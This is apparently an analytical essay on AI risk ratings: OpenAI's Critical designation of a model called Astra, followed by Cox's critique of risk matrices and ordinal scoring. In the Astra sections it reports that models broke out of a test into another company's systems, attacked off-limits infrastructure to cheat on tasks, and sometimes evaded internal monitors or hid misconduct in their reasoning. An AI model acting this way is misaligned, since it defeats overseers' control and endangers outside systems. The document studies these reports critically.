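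The adjustment matters most for the test of tacit knowledge, where it raises Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, a difference of 16 of the 60 questions. If Astra had answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, its score would have been about 86%, which is still above the threshold. The conclusion for this test therefore doesn't depend on assuming that Astra would have answered all 16 correctly, although the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

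OpenAI thinks that two of the tests Astra passed, on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. It is considering retiring both. Astra clearly passed one of the other two tests and clearly failed the other. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution and noted that further laboratory studies could change that conclusion.

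The indicative thresholds compare Astra with experts, and OpenAI doesn't link them to a probability of an attack. A score above the 80th percentile of a group of virologists on a written test doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon with the model's help. "High" here means that OpenAI couldn't confidently rule out the described ability, so the rating shouldn't be read as a measured increase in risk.

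OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical biology threshold, and Astra passed none of them. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its best score for predicting how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.

OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. That seems reasonable given the four results together, but the thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI says they were difficult to set for the three new tests, and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls its approach preliminary and expects to change the thresholds as it learns more.

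### Cybersecurity: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The cybersecurity rating came after a security failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

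On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to several days of internal tests and to expert assessments. Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI began to isolate Astra's test environments, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthen protection of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter security rules.

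By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited both the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it isn't possible to say how much of the delay came from the Critical threshold.

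On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. It gave two kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests measured how well Astra could find and exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on one of them, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. It therefore built another version from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
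- Experts tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

This is stronger evidence than the biology scores, because the tests involved real software and an ability very close to the one in the threshold. The threshold requires a model to develop exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, but the announcement describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI still had to judge that success there would carry over to many other systems.

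OpenAI's statements about Astra express different degrees of certainty. In August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in September it concluded that Astra had. In biology it assigned the High level as a precaution. The labels alone don't show these differences. A government comparing two models rated High would need to know whether each developer had shown that its model had the ability or had only been unable to rule it out.

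OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, and described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

### How firmly the Critical level bound OpenAI

The 2025 text requires development to halt until Critical safeguards exist, which suggests a different sequence of events. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none designed for Critical ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review published after the revision, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

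In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development but continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter controls. OpenAI says that on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra that it had put on hold. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI can argue that this complied with the framework. By the time it formally designated Astra Critical, it had already described the safeguards it thought such a model needed, so the condition for ending a halt was met. It had also imposed restrictions in August, when it only suspected that the model was Critical, which was more cautious than waiting for proof.

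This argument's weakness is that it lets OpenAI control when the obligation begins. If the duty to halt applies only after a formal designation, the company can keep working on a model while it gathers evidence and designs safeguards, then announce the designation and the safeguards together. Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to be extremely cautious with models it forecasts will reach the Critical level, which suggests that the date of the formal designation shouldn't matter so much. The events are best described as a substantial slowdown with a partial pause, rather than the full halt that the framework seems to require.

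The revised framework OpenAI expected was not ready in time for the designation. The company applied its existing thresholds to Astra on 1 September and to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical under its safety framework, up from High for its predecessor.

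OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes changes in practice, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Another change is the use of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. By then, OpenAI had released two models at a level for which it had expected to write new rules first, but it doesn't seem to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework.

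### The case for Astra's safeguards

After OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its ability to release the model depended on the safeguards. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from people misusing the model and from the model acting harmfully on its own.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect prohibited requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These measures could stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

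OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it did not have permission to attack. It gave the model very difficult security tasks that it could cheat on by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can automatically stop activity that appears unauthorised. Based on tests after the Hugging Face incident, the company believes that even the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented it.

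These results are good evidence that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in the situations that OpenAI tested, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 tests and a failure rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%. So even 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%, or nearly 300 failures in 10,000 similar tasks.

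A comparable test of GPT-6 Cyber did find rare failures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model left an off-limits service alone in all tests with its deployment safety instructions and in 99.93% of tests without them, a rate of seven failures per 10,000 tests. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often people use the model and how much damage a failure could do.

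On 9 September OpenAI updated Astra's system card to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to perform sabotage. This weakens one of the safeguards that the case for release relies on, although OpenAI has mostly seen the model evade monitors when instructed to.

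The framework sets no level of assurance that safeguards must meet, so an outsider can check whether a refusal rate improved from one model to the next, but not whether the remaining risk is low enough. The decision to release Astra therefore relied on judgement even more than the decision to rate it Critical did.

OpenAI's later decisions confirm that a model's level doesn't determine who can use it. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical, but OpenAI released Astra broadly and offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. Since Critical is the highest level, the framework has no separate label for the more capable model. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it sometimes needs more time to meet its safety standards.

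### Anthropic's verbal ratings

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (new ones). It also rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5.

Those words indicate that Anthropic considered the risk from the later model to be higher, but not how much higher. The change in wording would fit an increase from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Both are tenfold increases, but the second adds about a thousand times as much probability. The change could also reflect greater uncertainty about the later model, with no change in the assessors' best estimate. To decide whether the move from "very low" to "low" calls for new safeguards, a reader would need a range of probabilities for each term, or at least the reasons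 for the change.

A finding that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 doesn't distinguish one just below the threshold from one far below it. OpenAI's removal of its lower levels has the same drawback.

### Self-assessment

OpenAI and Anthropic place their own models in their own bands. The developer knows the most about its model and has access to versions that outsiders can't use, so it has to be involved. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because a higher band can delay a product or make it more expensive to run.

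OpenAI placed Astra in the highest band, Critical, even though the precautions were expensive. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. The rating is evidence that companies don't always rate their models too low. But it is easier for a company to admit that a model is Critical when it can still release the model, and a Critical rating may even help advertise a security product.

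Outside experts can provide evidence, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the decision. Under its framework, the company arranges independent capability tests when it decides that a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available. In August, it promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra.

It is also somewhat unclear who does this work inside OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

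An independent reviewer who checked only Astra's band would probably have agreed with OpenAI that the model was highly capable, and the release could still have gone ahead. A review of the safeguards would have mattered more, with authority to delay the release if the evidence for them was too weak.

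## What does the mathematics of ordinal scales allow?

A model rated Critical ranks above one rated High, but the ratings don't show how far above. Even that order can be wrong when the models are compared by harm. Analysts have worked out when this happens in risk matrices, where designers can put numbers on both axes.

The best-known analysis is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox. It showed that a matrix can give identical ratings to very different risks (range compression) and can rate the smaller of two risks higher (rank reversal). The matrix for the retailer's refund agent has both problems.

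### Range compression and rank reversal

Each cell of that matrix has a smallest and a largest possible expected loss. The smallest is the lowest likelihood in the cell times the lowest loss, and the largest is the highest likelihood times the highest loss. Combining the cells in each band gives these ranges:

| Band | Sum of class numbers | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 or 3 | $1 to $1,000 |
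| Medium | 4 or 5 | $100 to $100,000 |
| High | 6 | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Critical | 7 or 8 | $100,000 to $100 million |

The medium band covers a thousandfold range of expected losses and overlaps with the bands on either side, which makes rank reversal possible. A hazard with a 0.09 chance per year of a $900,000 loss has an expected annual loss of $81,000, but it is rated medium because its classes add up to 5. A hazard with a 0.011 chance per year of a $1 million loss has an expected annual loss of $11,000, but it is rated high because its classes add up to 6.

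Bands two steps apart don't overlap in this matrix, so a high hazard always has a larger expected loss than a low one, and a critical hazard a larger one than a medium one.

How much the overlaps matter depends on where a company's hazards lie. Suppose they fall evenly across the 16 cells, and evenly within each cell on logarithmic axes. About 30% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards would then be at least two bands apart, which guarantees that the ratings put them in the right order. Another 30% would share a band, so the ratings wouldn't rank them. The remaining 40% would be in neighbouring bands, and only about 2% of those pairs, or less than 1% of all pairs, would be in the wrong order.

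Under these assumptions, range compression is a much bigger problem than rank reversal. Hazards that cluster near the class limits would produce more reversals.

The two problems can also distort spending. Cox argues that a company can't allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories, and the two hazards above show why. Suppose one measure cuts the likelihood of the $900,000 loss from 0.09 to 0.002. Expected loss falls by $79,200 a year, but the hazard stays medium. Another measure cuts the likelihood of the $1 million loss from 0.011 to 0.009. Expected loss falls by only $2,000 a year, but the hazard drops from high to medium. A manager whose target is to reduce the number of high risks would choose the second measure.

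### Cox's three conditions

Cox then asked what a matrix must look like if its ratings are to agree with the underlying numbers at least roughly. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains the paper, sets out three conditions:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in the top band is larger than every risk in the bottom band.
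- **Betweenness.** If likelihood and severity both rise gradually, a hazard can't go from the bottom band to the top one without passing through a band in between.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks should have equal ratings. No grid of rectangles can achieve this fully, so Cox applies it only to the top and bottom bands. A cell belongs in the top band if it contains risks as large as those in other top cells and none as small as those in a bottom cell. The rule for the bottom band is the mirror image.

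The conditions sound undemanding, but they leave almost no choice. If both axes run from 0 to 1 in equal steps and the matrix has three bands, only one three-by-three design and one four-by-four design meet all of them. Krisper reports that a five-by-five matrix has two possible designs. The four-by-four version looks like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 0.25 | Severity 0.25 to 0.5 | Severity 0.5 to 0.75 | Severity 0.75 to 1 |
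|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 0 to 0.25 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The proof relies on the shape of the curves that connect points of equal risk. If risk is likelihood times severity, all hazards with a risk of 0.1 lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher severity needs a lower likelihood to give the same product. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve always cuts across them.

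Under weak consistency, a low cell can't share an edge with a high cell. If it did, part of the low cell would lie above the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge and part of the high cell would lie below it, so some low risks would be larger than some high ones. A matrix therefore needs at least three bands.

For a similar reason, no cell in the bottom row or the left column can be rated high. Both axes start at zero, so a curve for a very small risk passes through every cell in both. Each of these cells therefore contains risks as small as some in the bottom-left cell, which is rated low. The other two conditions then rule out medium ratings too.

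As a result, a hazard with a 20% chance of the worst possible loss has to be rated low. Few safety engineers would accept that rating for a disaster, but it has to cover the whole cell, which is wide enough to include hazards with almost no chance of happening.

Even this design has rank reversals, because Cox's conditions guarantee only the order of the top and bottom bands. A hazard with likelihood and severity both at 0.26 has a risk of about 0.07 and is rated medium, while one with a likelihood of 0.24 and a severity of 0.99 is rated low, although its risk of about 0.24 is more than three times as large.

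### What the results assume

The theorem assumes that risk is a known formula, usually likelihood times severity, and that a hazard may lie anywhere in its cell, though hazards need not be evenly spread. An organisation that is averse to disasters could reject the formula and rate rare catastrophes higher than their expected loss implies. Cox's proof would then not show that the organisation's matrix is inconsistent, but the organisation would need to specify how much extra weight it gives to large losses.

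Cox's best-known figure needs an assumption about how hazards are spread. In his view, a typical matrix can put only a small share of random pairs of hazards in the right order without ambiguity, and he gives "less than 10%" as an example. A comparison is unambiguous only if every risk in one band is larger than every risk in the other. In Cox's three-by-three design, that is true only of pairs with one low and one high hazard. Five of the nine cells are low and one is high, so if hazards are spread evenly, the share of such pairs is:

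2 × (5/9) × (1/9) = 10/81, or about 12%

The same calculation gives about 22% for the four-by-four design. These designs meet all three conditions. If a matrix breaks weak consistency, its top and bottom bands overlap too, and it may have no unambiguous pairs. "Less than 10%" therefore illustrates how little some matrices guarantee. It doesn't mean that matrices get 90% of comparisons wrong, because most of the other pairs are either tied or in the right order without a guarantee.

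The theorem also treats severity as a single number, although most hazards have several possible outcomes. Cox argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose an AI agent has a 0.03 chance per year of a serious error, which would cost $50,000 nine times out of ten and $5 million otherwise. On the retailer's matrix, an analyst who uses the most likely loss puts it in class 1, and one who uses the average of $545,000 puts it in class 2. Both get a medium rating. A third analyst, who uses the worst case, puts it in class 3 and gets a high rating. All three have the same information, and the matrix has no rule for which loss to use.

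### Logarithmic axes

Much of the trouble in Cox's designs comes from axes with equal steps that start at zero. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) proposes logarithmic axes, on which each class covers a fixed ratio, such as tenfold, instead of a fixed difference. Levine argues that such matrices better separate hazards that differ greatly in size.

The retailer's matrix has logarithmic axes, which remove the odd result for rare disasters. On these axes, the lines of equal risk are straight diagonals that cross only some of the cells in the bottom row. A rare hazard with a very large loss can therefore be rated medium or high without breaking weak consistency.

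The cells are still coarse. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, if adjacent classes differ by a factor of ten, risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell. If designers narrowed each class to a factor of about 3.2, risk would vary by only a factor of ten within a cell, but the retailer's 16 cells would become 64. Assessors would also need estimates good enough to choose between the narrower classes.

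The benefit of logarithmic axes also depends on having limits at both ends. Suppose the retailer changed its lowest likelihood class to "below 0.001". A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $50 million, which is an expected loss of five cents a year, would then be rated medium, while a hazard with an expected loss of $800 a year could be rated low. The lowest likelihood class in the UK's National Risk Register, below 0.2%, is open in this way. An open class at the top causes range compression instead. If a company's highest loss class is "above $20 million", losses of $21 million and $50 billion are in the same class.

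### When ratings are worse than chance

Cox claims that when hazards become less likely as their severity rises, a matrix can be "worse than useless", so that a manager would do better to choose between hazards at random. More severe hazards are often less likely, partly because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events.

In Cox's example, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and every hazard lies on the line

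p = 0.75 − x

where p is likelihood and x is severity. The matrix has two classes on each axis, with the boundary at 0.5. A hazard is low if both values are in the lower class, medium if one is in the upper class, and high if both are.

| Severity | Likelihood | Risk (p times x) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
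| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

The product of the two values is largest in the middle of the line, where both are below 0.5. Every low hazard therefore has a risk above 0.125, and every medium hazard has a risk of 0.125 or less. A manager who deals with medium hazards before low ones always deals with the smaller risks first, whereas choosing at random between a medium and a low hazard would pick the larger risk first half the time.

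The example proves that this can happen, but a negative relationship isn't enough to cause it. If the hazards lie on the line p = 1.25 − x, the middle of the line falls in the high cell. The high hazards then have risks of at least 0.375 and the medium ones have risks below 0.375, so the same matrix puts the bands in the right order. Eight to Late is too sweeping in suggesting that a random ranking is better whenever the correlation is negative, because the result also depends on where the hazards lie relative to the class limits.

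Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's claim on real data. They used Canadian estimates of how common 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit were between 1987 and 1996, and assigned the infections severity scores from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). They then placed the infections in a matrix with logarithmic classes and compared the bands with frequency times severity.

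Both of the real infections rated medium had larger calculated risks than all those rated low, but risks within the low band covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four more hazards from a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, although a common virus with a larger risk was rated low.

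Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that Cox's concern was valid but of limited practical scope in this case, and that matrices should inform decisions rather than drive them. Their test was small, and the severity scores were judgements. None of the real infections was rated above medium, probably because blood services had already reduced the worst risks, so the data couldn't show how the matrix would perform on large risks.

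### Multiplying and adding ranks

Many organisations number their classes and multiply the numbers. Krisper's example is failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that rates severity from 1 to 10 and multiplies it by ratings for other factors to get a "risk priority number".

An ordinal scale allows any numbers that keep the ratings in order, but different numbers can rank the same hazards differently. For example, one hazard might have high likelihood and low severity, and another might be medium on both. If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, multiplying likelihood by severity gives 3 for the first hazard and 4 for the second, so the second ranks higher. If they are 1, 2 and 5, which keeps the same order, the products are 5 and 4, and the first ranks higher.

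Adding the ranks doesn't solve this unless the numbers have a fixed meaning. They do if each class covers the same ratio, because of a basic property of logarithms:

log(likelihood × loss) = log(likelihood) + log(loss)

The class numbers in the retailer's matrix are rounded logarithms, so adding them approximates multiplying likelihood by loss. The same property is the best justification for the sums in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262.

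Multiplying the ranks of such classes means multiplying logarithms, which doesn't correspond to expected loss. It also ranks rare disasters too low. Suppose the retailer adds a fifth loss class, from $100 million to $1 billion. A hazard in likelihood class 1 and loss class 5 has an expected loss of $10,000 to $1 million a year, and one in likelihood class 2 and loss class 3 has an expected loss of $1,000 to $100,000 a year. Adding the ranks gives 6 for the first and 5 for the second, which is the right order for typical hazards in those cells. Multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which puts the rare disaster second even though its expected loss is typically ten times larger.

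Adding the two class numbers ranks hazards reliably by expected loss only if both axes use the same ratio between classes. Suppose likelihood classes rise fivefold and loss classes tenfold. A hazard that is four likelihood classes higher and three loss classes lower than another scores one more point, but its expected loss is more than a third smaller, because its likelihood is 625 times as high and its loss is a thousandth of the size. To correct this, the designer would have to give each likelihood step a weight of about 0.7, the base-10 logarithm of five, and each loss step a weight of 1.

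The total score in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment would measure the size of the impact only if every point represented the same amount of impact, whichever answer it came from. When there are enough past cases, designers can instead derive weights statistically from those cases. Krisper describes an Austrian scheme for predicting long-term unemployment that did this, but its weights reproduced existing disadvantages, such as lower scores for women, and caused a public dispute.

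### The petroleum review and Krisper's catalogue

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices. According to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, they found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They removed those from before 2000 and kept the 68 that both recommended and demonstrated a matrix. After removing papers that repeated the same example, they had 30.

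In most of the 30 papers examined, the colours were inconsistent. For example, some red cells contained smaller risks than some yellow ones. The papers also numbered the classes in different directions. Five gave the lowest numbers to the most likely or most serious events, and the rest gave them the highest.

When an analyst multiplies likelihood by severity, the order of hazards can depend on whether the worst class is numbered 5 or 1, though this choice shouldn't matter. On a five-class scale where 5 is worst, hazard A has a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1, and hazard B has a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2. Their products are 5 and 6, so B ranks as the greater risk. If 1 is worst, A's ratings become 1 and 5, and B's become 3 and 4. The products are now 5 and 12, and since lower numbers are worse, A ranks as the greater risk. Adding the ratings instead ranks A higher under both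 numberings.

The three researchers also varied the class widths. Unless the consequence scores were in ascending order, the ranking of the risks depended on these widths, and a small change in them could shift the ranking a lot.

The review adapted the "lie factor" to measure distortion by comparing the proportions shown in a graphic with those in the data. In the retailer's matrix, losses in class 4 are a thousand times as large as those in class 1, but the class number is only four times as high. None of the 30 papers contained enough data to calculate the factor, so the review shows that distortion is possible in these papers but not how large it was.

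According to JPT's summary, a logarithmic plot also distorts proportions, but it treats all the data in the same way, while an ordinary matrix distorts different parts by different amounts. Regular logarithmic classes avoid this uneven distortion. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* presents another remedy, a matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk increases. People using it in the Centre's study answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

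*The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same 30 papers, concludes that the problems are inherent in the structure of matrices and can't be overcome. This is true of the ties and overlaps, but a designer can fix the problems that come from the direction of the scores and the choice between multiplying and adding.

Krisper's review of the wider literature lists 24 problems and sorts them by the stage of an assessment at which they arise:

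| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing the factors | Missing factors, correlated factors, irrelevant factors, non-linear effects |
| Rating each factor | Ordinal scales, arbitrary scale definitions, range compression, ambiguity, neglected uncertainty, errors near class limits, human bias, human inconsistency |
| Combining the ratings | Undefined arithmetic, arbitrary formulas, dominating factors, neglected correlations |
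| Ranking the results | Arbitrary thresholds, inconsistency, incoherence, ties within a band, rank reversal, unknown confidence |
| Deciding | A false impression of benefit, slow feedback |

Krisper concludes that organisations should use fully quantitative methods instead. The count of 24 problems is somewhat inflated, since several entries describe the same loss of information at different stages. For example, neglecting uncertainty in the ratings leads to unknown confidence in the results. Krisper acknowledges that some problems affect quantitative methods too. An analyst who overlooks a way for a system to fail will leave it out of a calculation just as easily as a matrix. Neither method gives quick feedback if the harm takes years to appear.

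### The value of discussion

Practitioners often reply that a matrix is mainly a tool for talking about risk. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices keep workshops on track and promote discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". Talbot accepts most of the findings against matrices but thinks the critics studied poorly defined ones, without the inputs that people use in practice.

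Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the petroleum review, some practitioners defended matrices as good communication tools despite their flaws. He answered that using them meant "having the wrong conversation". Krisper cites the risk author Douglas Hubbard, who warns that talking about risks can give people a sense of achievement even if their decisions don't improve.

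The practitioners' argument is reasonable for a workshop where people explain their estimates and challenge each other's. It is a weak reason to pass on only the band afterwards, because the people who use the band weren't part of the discussion. The argument also applies beyond matrices, since a group could discuss a range of probabilities just as well.

Organisations could find out whether their matrices lead to good decisions by comparing ratings with outcomes, but Cox found little rigorous research of this kind. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, proposes a framework for warnings that includes a consistent method of evaluation. Weather services are well placed to use such a method because they issue many warnings and soon learn what happened, but an AI developer that rates the risk of a catastrophe has no similar record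 of ratings and outcomes to compare.

### Capability thresholds

The capability levels that frontier developers use have no likelihood axis, so Cox's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The designs his theorem forces result from laying a rectangular grid over curves of equal risk, and a single scale has no grid. If a level depended on one accurately measured ability, such as the share of a fixed set of computer systems that a model could break into, a model with a higher level would always have more of that ability.

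Range compression does carry over to AI risk bands, because it affects any scale with fewer levels than there are cases to distinguish. It is most severe in a top level with no upper limit, such as the Critical level that Astra shares with GPT-6 Cyber.

Many thresholds also combine several abilities, so they implicitly form a matrix. OpenAI's biology thresholds depend on whether the help goes to a novice or an expert, and on whether that person can use it to make a known threat or a new one. The thresholds don't include the numbers needed to determine whether the High or the Critical combination does more harm.

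Suppose a model rated High adds a 1% chance per year of an attack with a known agent that would kill 5,000 people, which is 50 expected deaths. A model rated Critical adds a one-in-100,000 chance of an attack with a new agent that would kill a million, which is 10 expected deaths. The High model is then the greater risk. If the second chance is one in 10,000, the Critical model is the greater risk, with 100 expected deaths. Without such estimates, nobody can check whether the two levels meet even Cox's weakest condition. Anthropic's separate thresholds avoid part of this difficulty.

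Cox's worst case has a parallel in AI. Developers usually put the strictest safeguards and access limits on their most capable models, so as capability rises, possible misuse becomes more severe but less likely. Suppose a Critical model could cause ten times as much harm per successful misuse as a High one, but its safeguards and access limits make successful misuse a hundred times rarer. Its expected loss from misuse is then a tenth of the High model's, even though its rating is higher.

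## Can bands be combined across hazards, models and developers?

A risk band describes one hazard or one model, but a company with forty AI agents faces the hazards from all of them, and the public faces the hazards from every developer's models. Someone has to combine the ratings to judge whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Why a set of bands has no total

Suppose system X has one critical hazard and two low ones, while system Y has one high hazard and two medium ones. If low, medium, high and critical count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, X scores 6 and Y scores 7. If they count as 1, 5, 20 and 1,000, X scores 1,002 and Y scores 30. Both sets of numbers keep the bands in order, so the bands alone don't determine which system has the higher total.

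Some comparisons don't depend on the numbers assigned to the bands. If Y's high hazard were critical instead, each of Y's hazards would rank at least as high as its counterpart in X, and Y would score higher under any numbering that keeps the bands in order.

The result can also depend on how the scores are combined. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, compares two biological agents on three properties, each scored from 1 to 6. Scores of 3 and 4 count as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. Agent A scores 3, 3 and 6, and agent B scores 4, 4 and 4. A looks worse by its labels, with two mediums and a high against B's three mediums. Adding or averaging the scores gives a tie, and multiplying them puts B ahead, 64 to 54. (Rozell mistakenly gives A's product as 36, but the order is the same.) According to Rozell, labels and scores are sure to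 agree only if each label stands for a single value, which would mean that all risks in a band were the same size.

The retailer's matrix has limits in dollars, so users can at least calculate a range for the total. A medium hazard has an expected loss of $100 to $100,000 a year, so twenty of them together have an expected loss of $2,000 to $2 million. One critical hazard has an expected loss of $100,000 to $100 million, so either could be the larger risk. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence allows designers to label each cell of a matrix with an expected loss, such as £45,000 per year, instead of a word. Users can add those figures, although each one represents a range of different risks.

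### Averages, counts and the highest band

Averaging is the least useful way to combine bands. If low counts as 1 and critical as 4, a system with a single critical hazard averages 4. If staff then find nine low hazards, the average drops to 1.3, even though the known risk has gone up. A team could therefore improve its average by searching for trivial problems.

A count, such as "one critical, three high and twelve medium", keeps more of the information. But a manager comparing two such counts has to decide how many medium hazards are as bad as one critical hazard. If the manager compares the critical hazards first and looks at the lower bands only to break ties, no number of medium hazards can outweigh a critical one.

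Another option is to give the whole system the band of its worst hazard. This rule is simple, and it avoids hiding a severe risk in an average. It is also valid on an ordinal scale, because the highest band stays the same under any numbering that keeps the order. The rule works well for a release decision in which one unacceptable risk is enough to stop the release.

OpenAI used this rule for its GPT-4o model. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports low risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and borderline medium risk in persuasion. The overall rating was therefore medium. OpenAI attributes the rule to its Preparedness Framework, but the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) doesn't state it. The framework refers to "overall post-mitigation risk" without giving a formula, and its sample scorecard has no row for an overall score.

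Under a similar principle in the framework, OpenAI's commitments apply when the risk in any one category rises, because capabilities in different areas may improve at different speeds. This has the same effect on the release decision as the highest-band rule, since a single category above medium after safeguards was enough to block deployment.

Readers could learn little about GPT-4o from its overall rating of medium, because a model rated medium in all four categories would have had the same overall rating. GPT-4o's rating came from its text, which was more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons on political topics, though not in aggregate. In cybersecurity, the model solved 1% of professional-level hacking challenges.

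The rule also misses risks that arise when abilities from different categories are combined. OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were likely to interact and that it had grouped some risks partly for convenience. It tested social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) under persuasion rather than cybersecurity. A criminal could use a model's persuasive skill to obtain a password and its hacking skill to exploit the access. The model might be rated medium in both categories, and therefore medium overall, even though the two abilities together would make the criminal much more effective.

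*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post written soon after the framework appeared, raised the concern that a system could kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. The post attributed this to thresholds that were too high. Lower thresholds would help, but they wouldn't account for several moderate risks adding up.

### Accumulation and splitting

A system could have twenty hazards, each with a 0.0625 chance per year of an $800,000 loss. Each hazard is medium on the retailer's matrix and has an expected loss of $50,000 a year, so the system's total expected loss is $1 million a year. A second system could have a single hazard with a 0.2 chance per year of a $1 million loss. That hazard is critical, but its expected loss is $200,000 a year. The highest-band rule rates the first system medium and the second critical, although the first has five times the expected loss.

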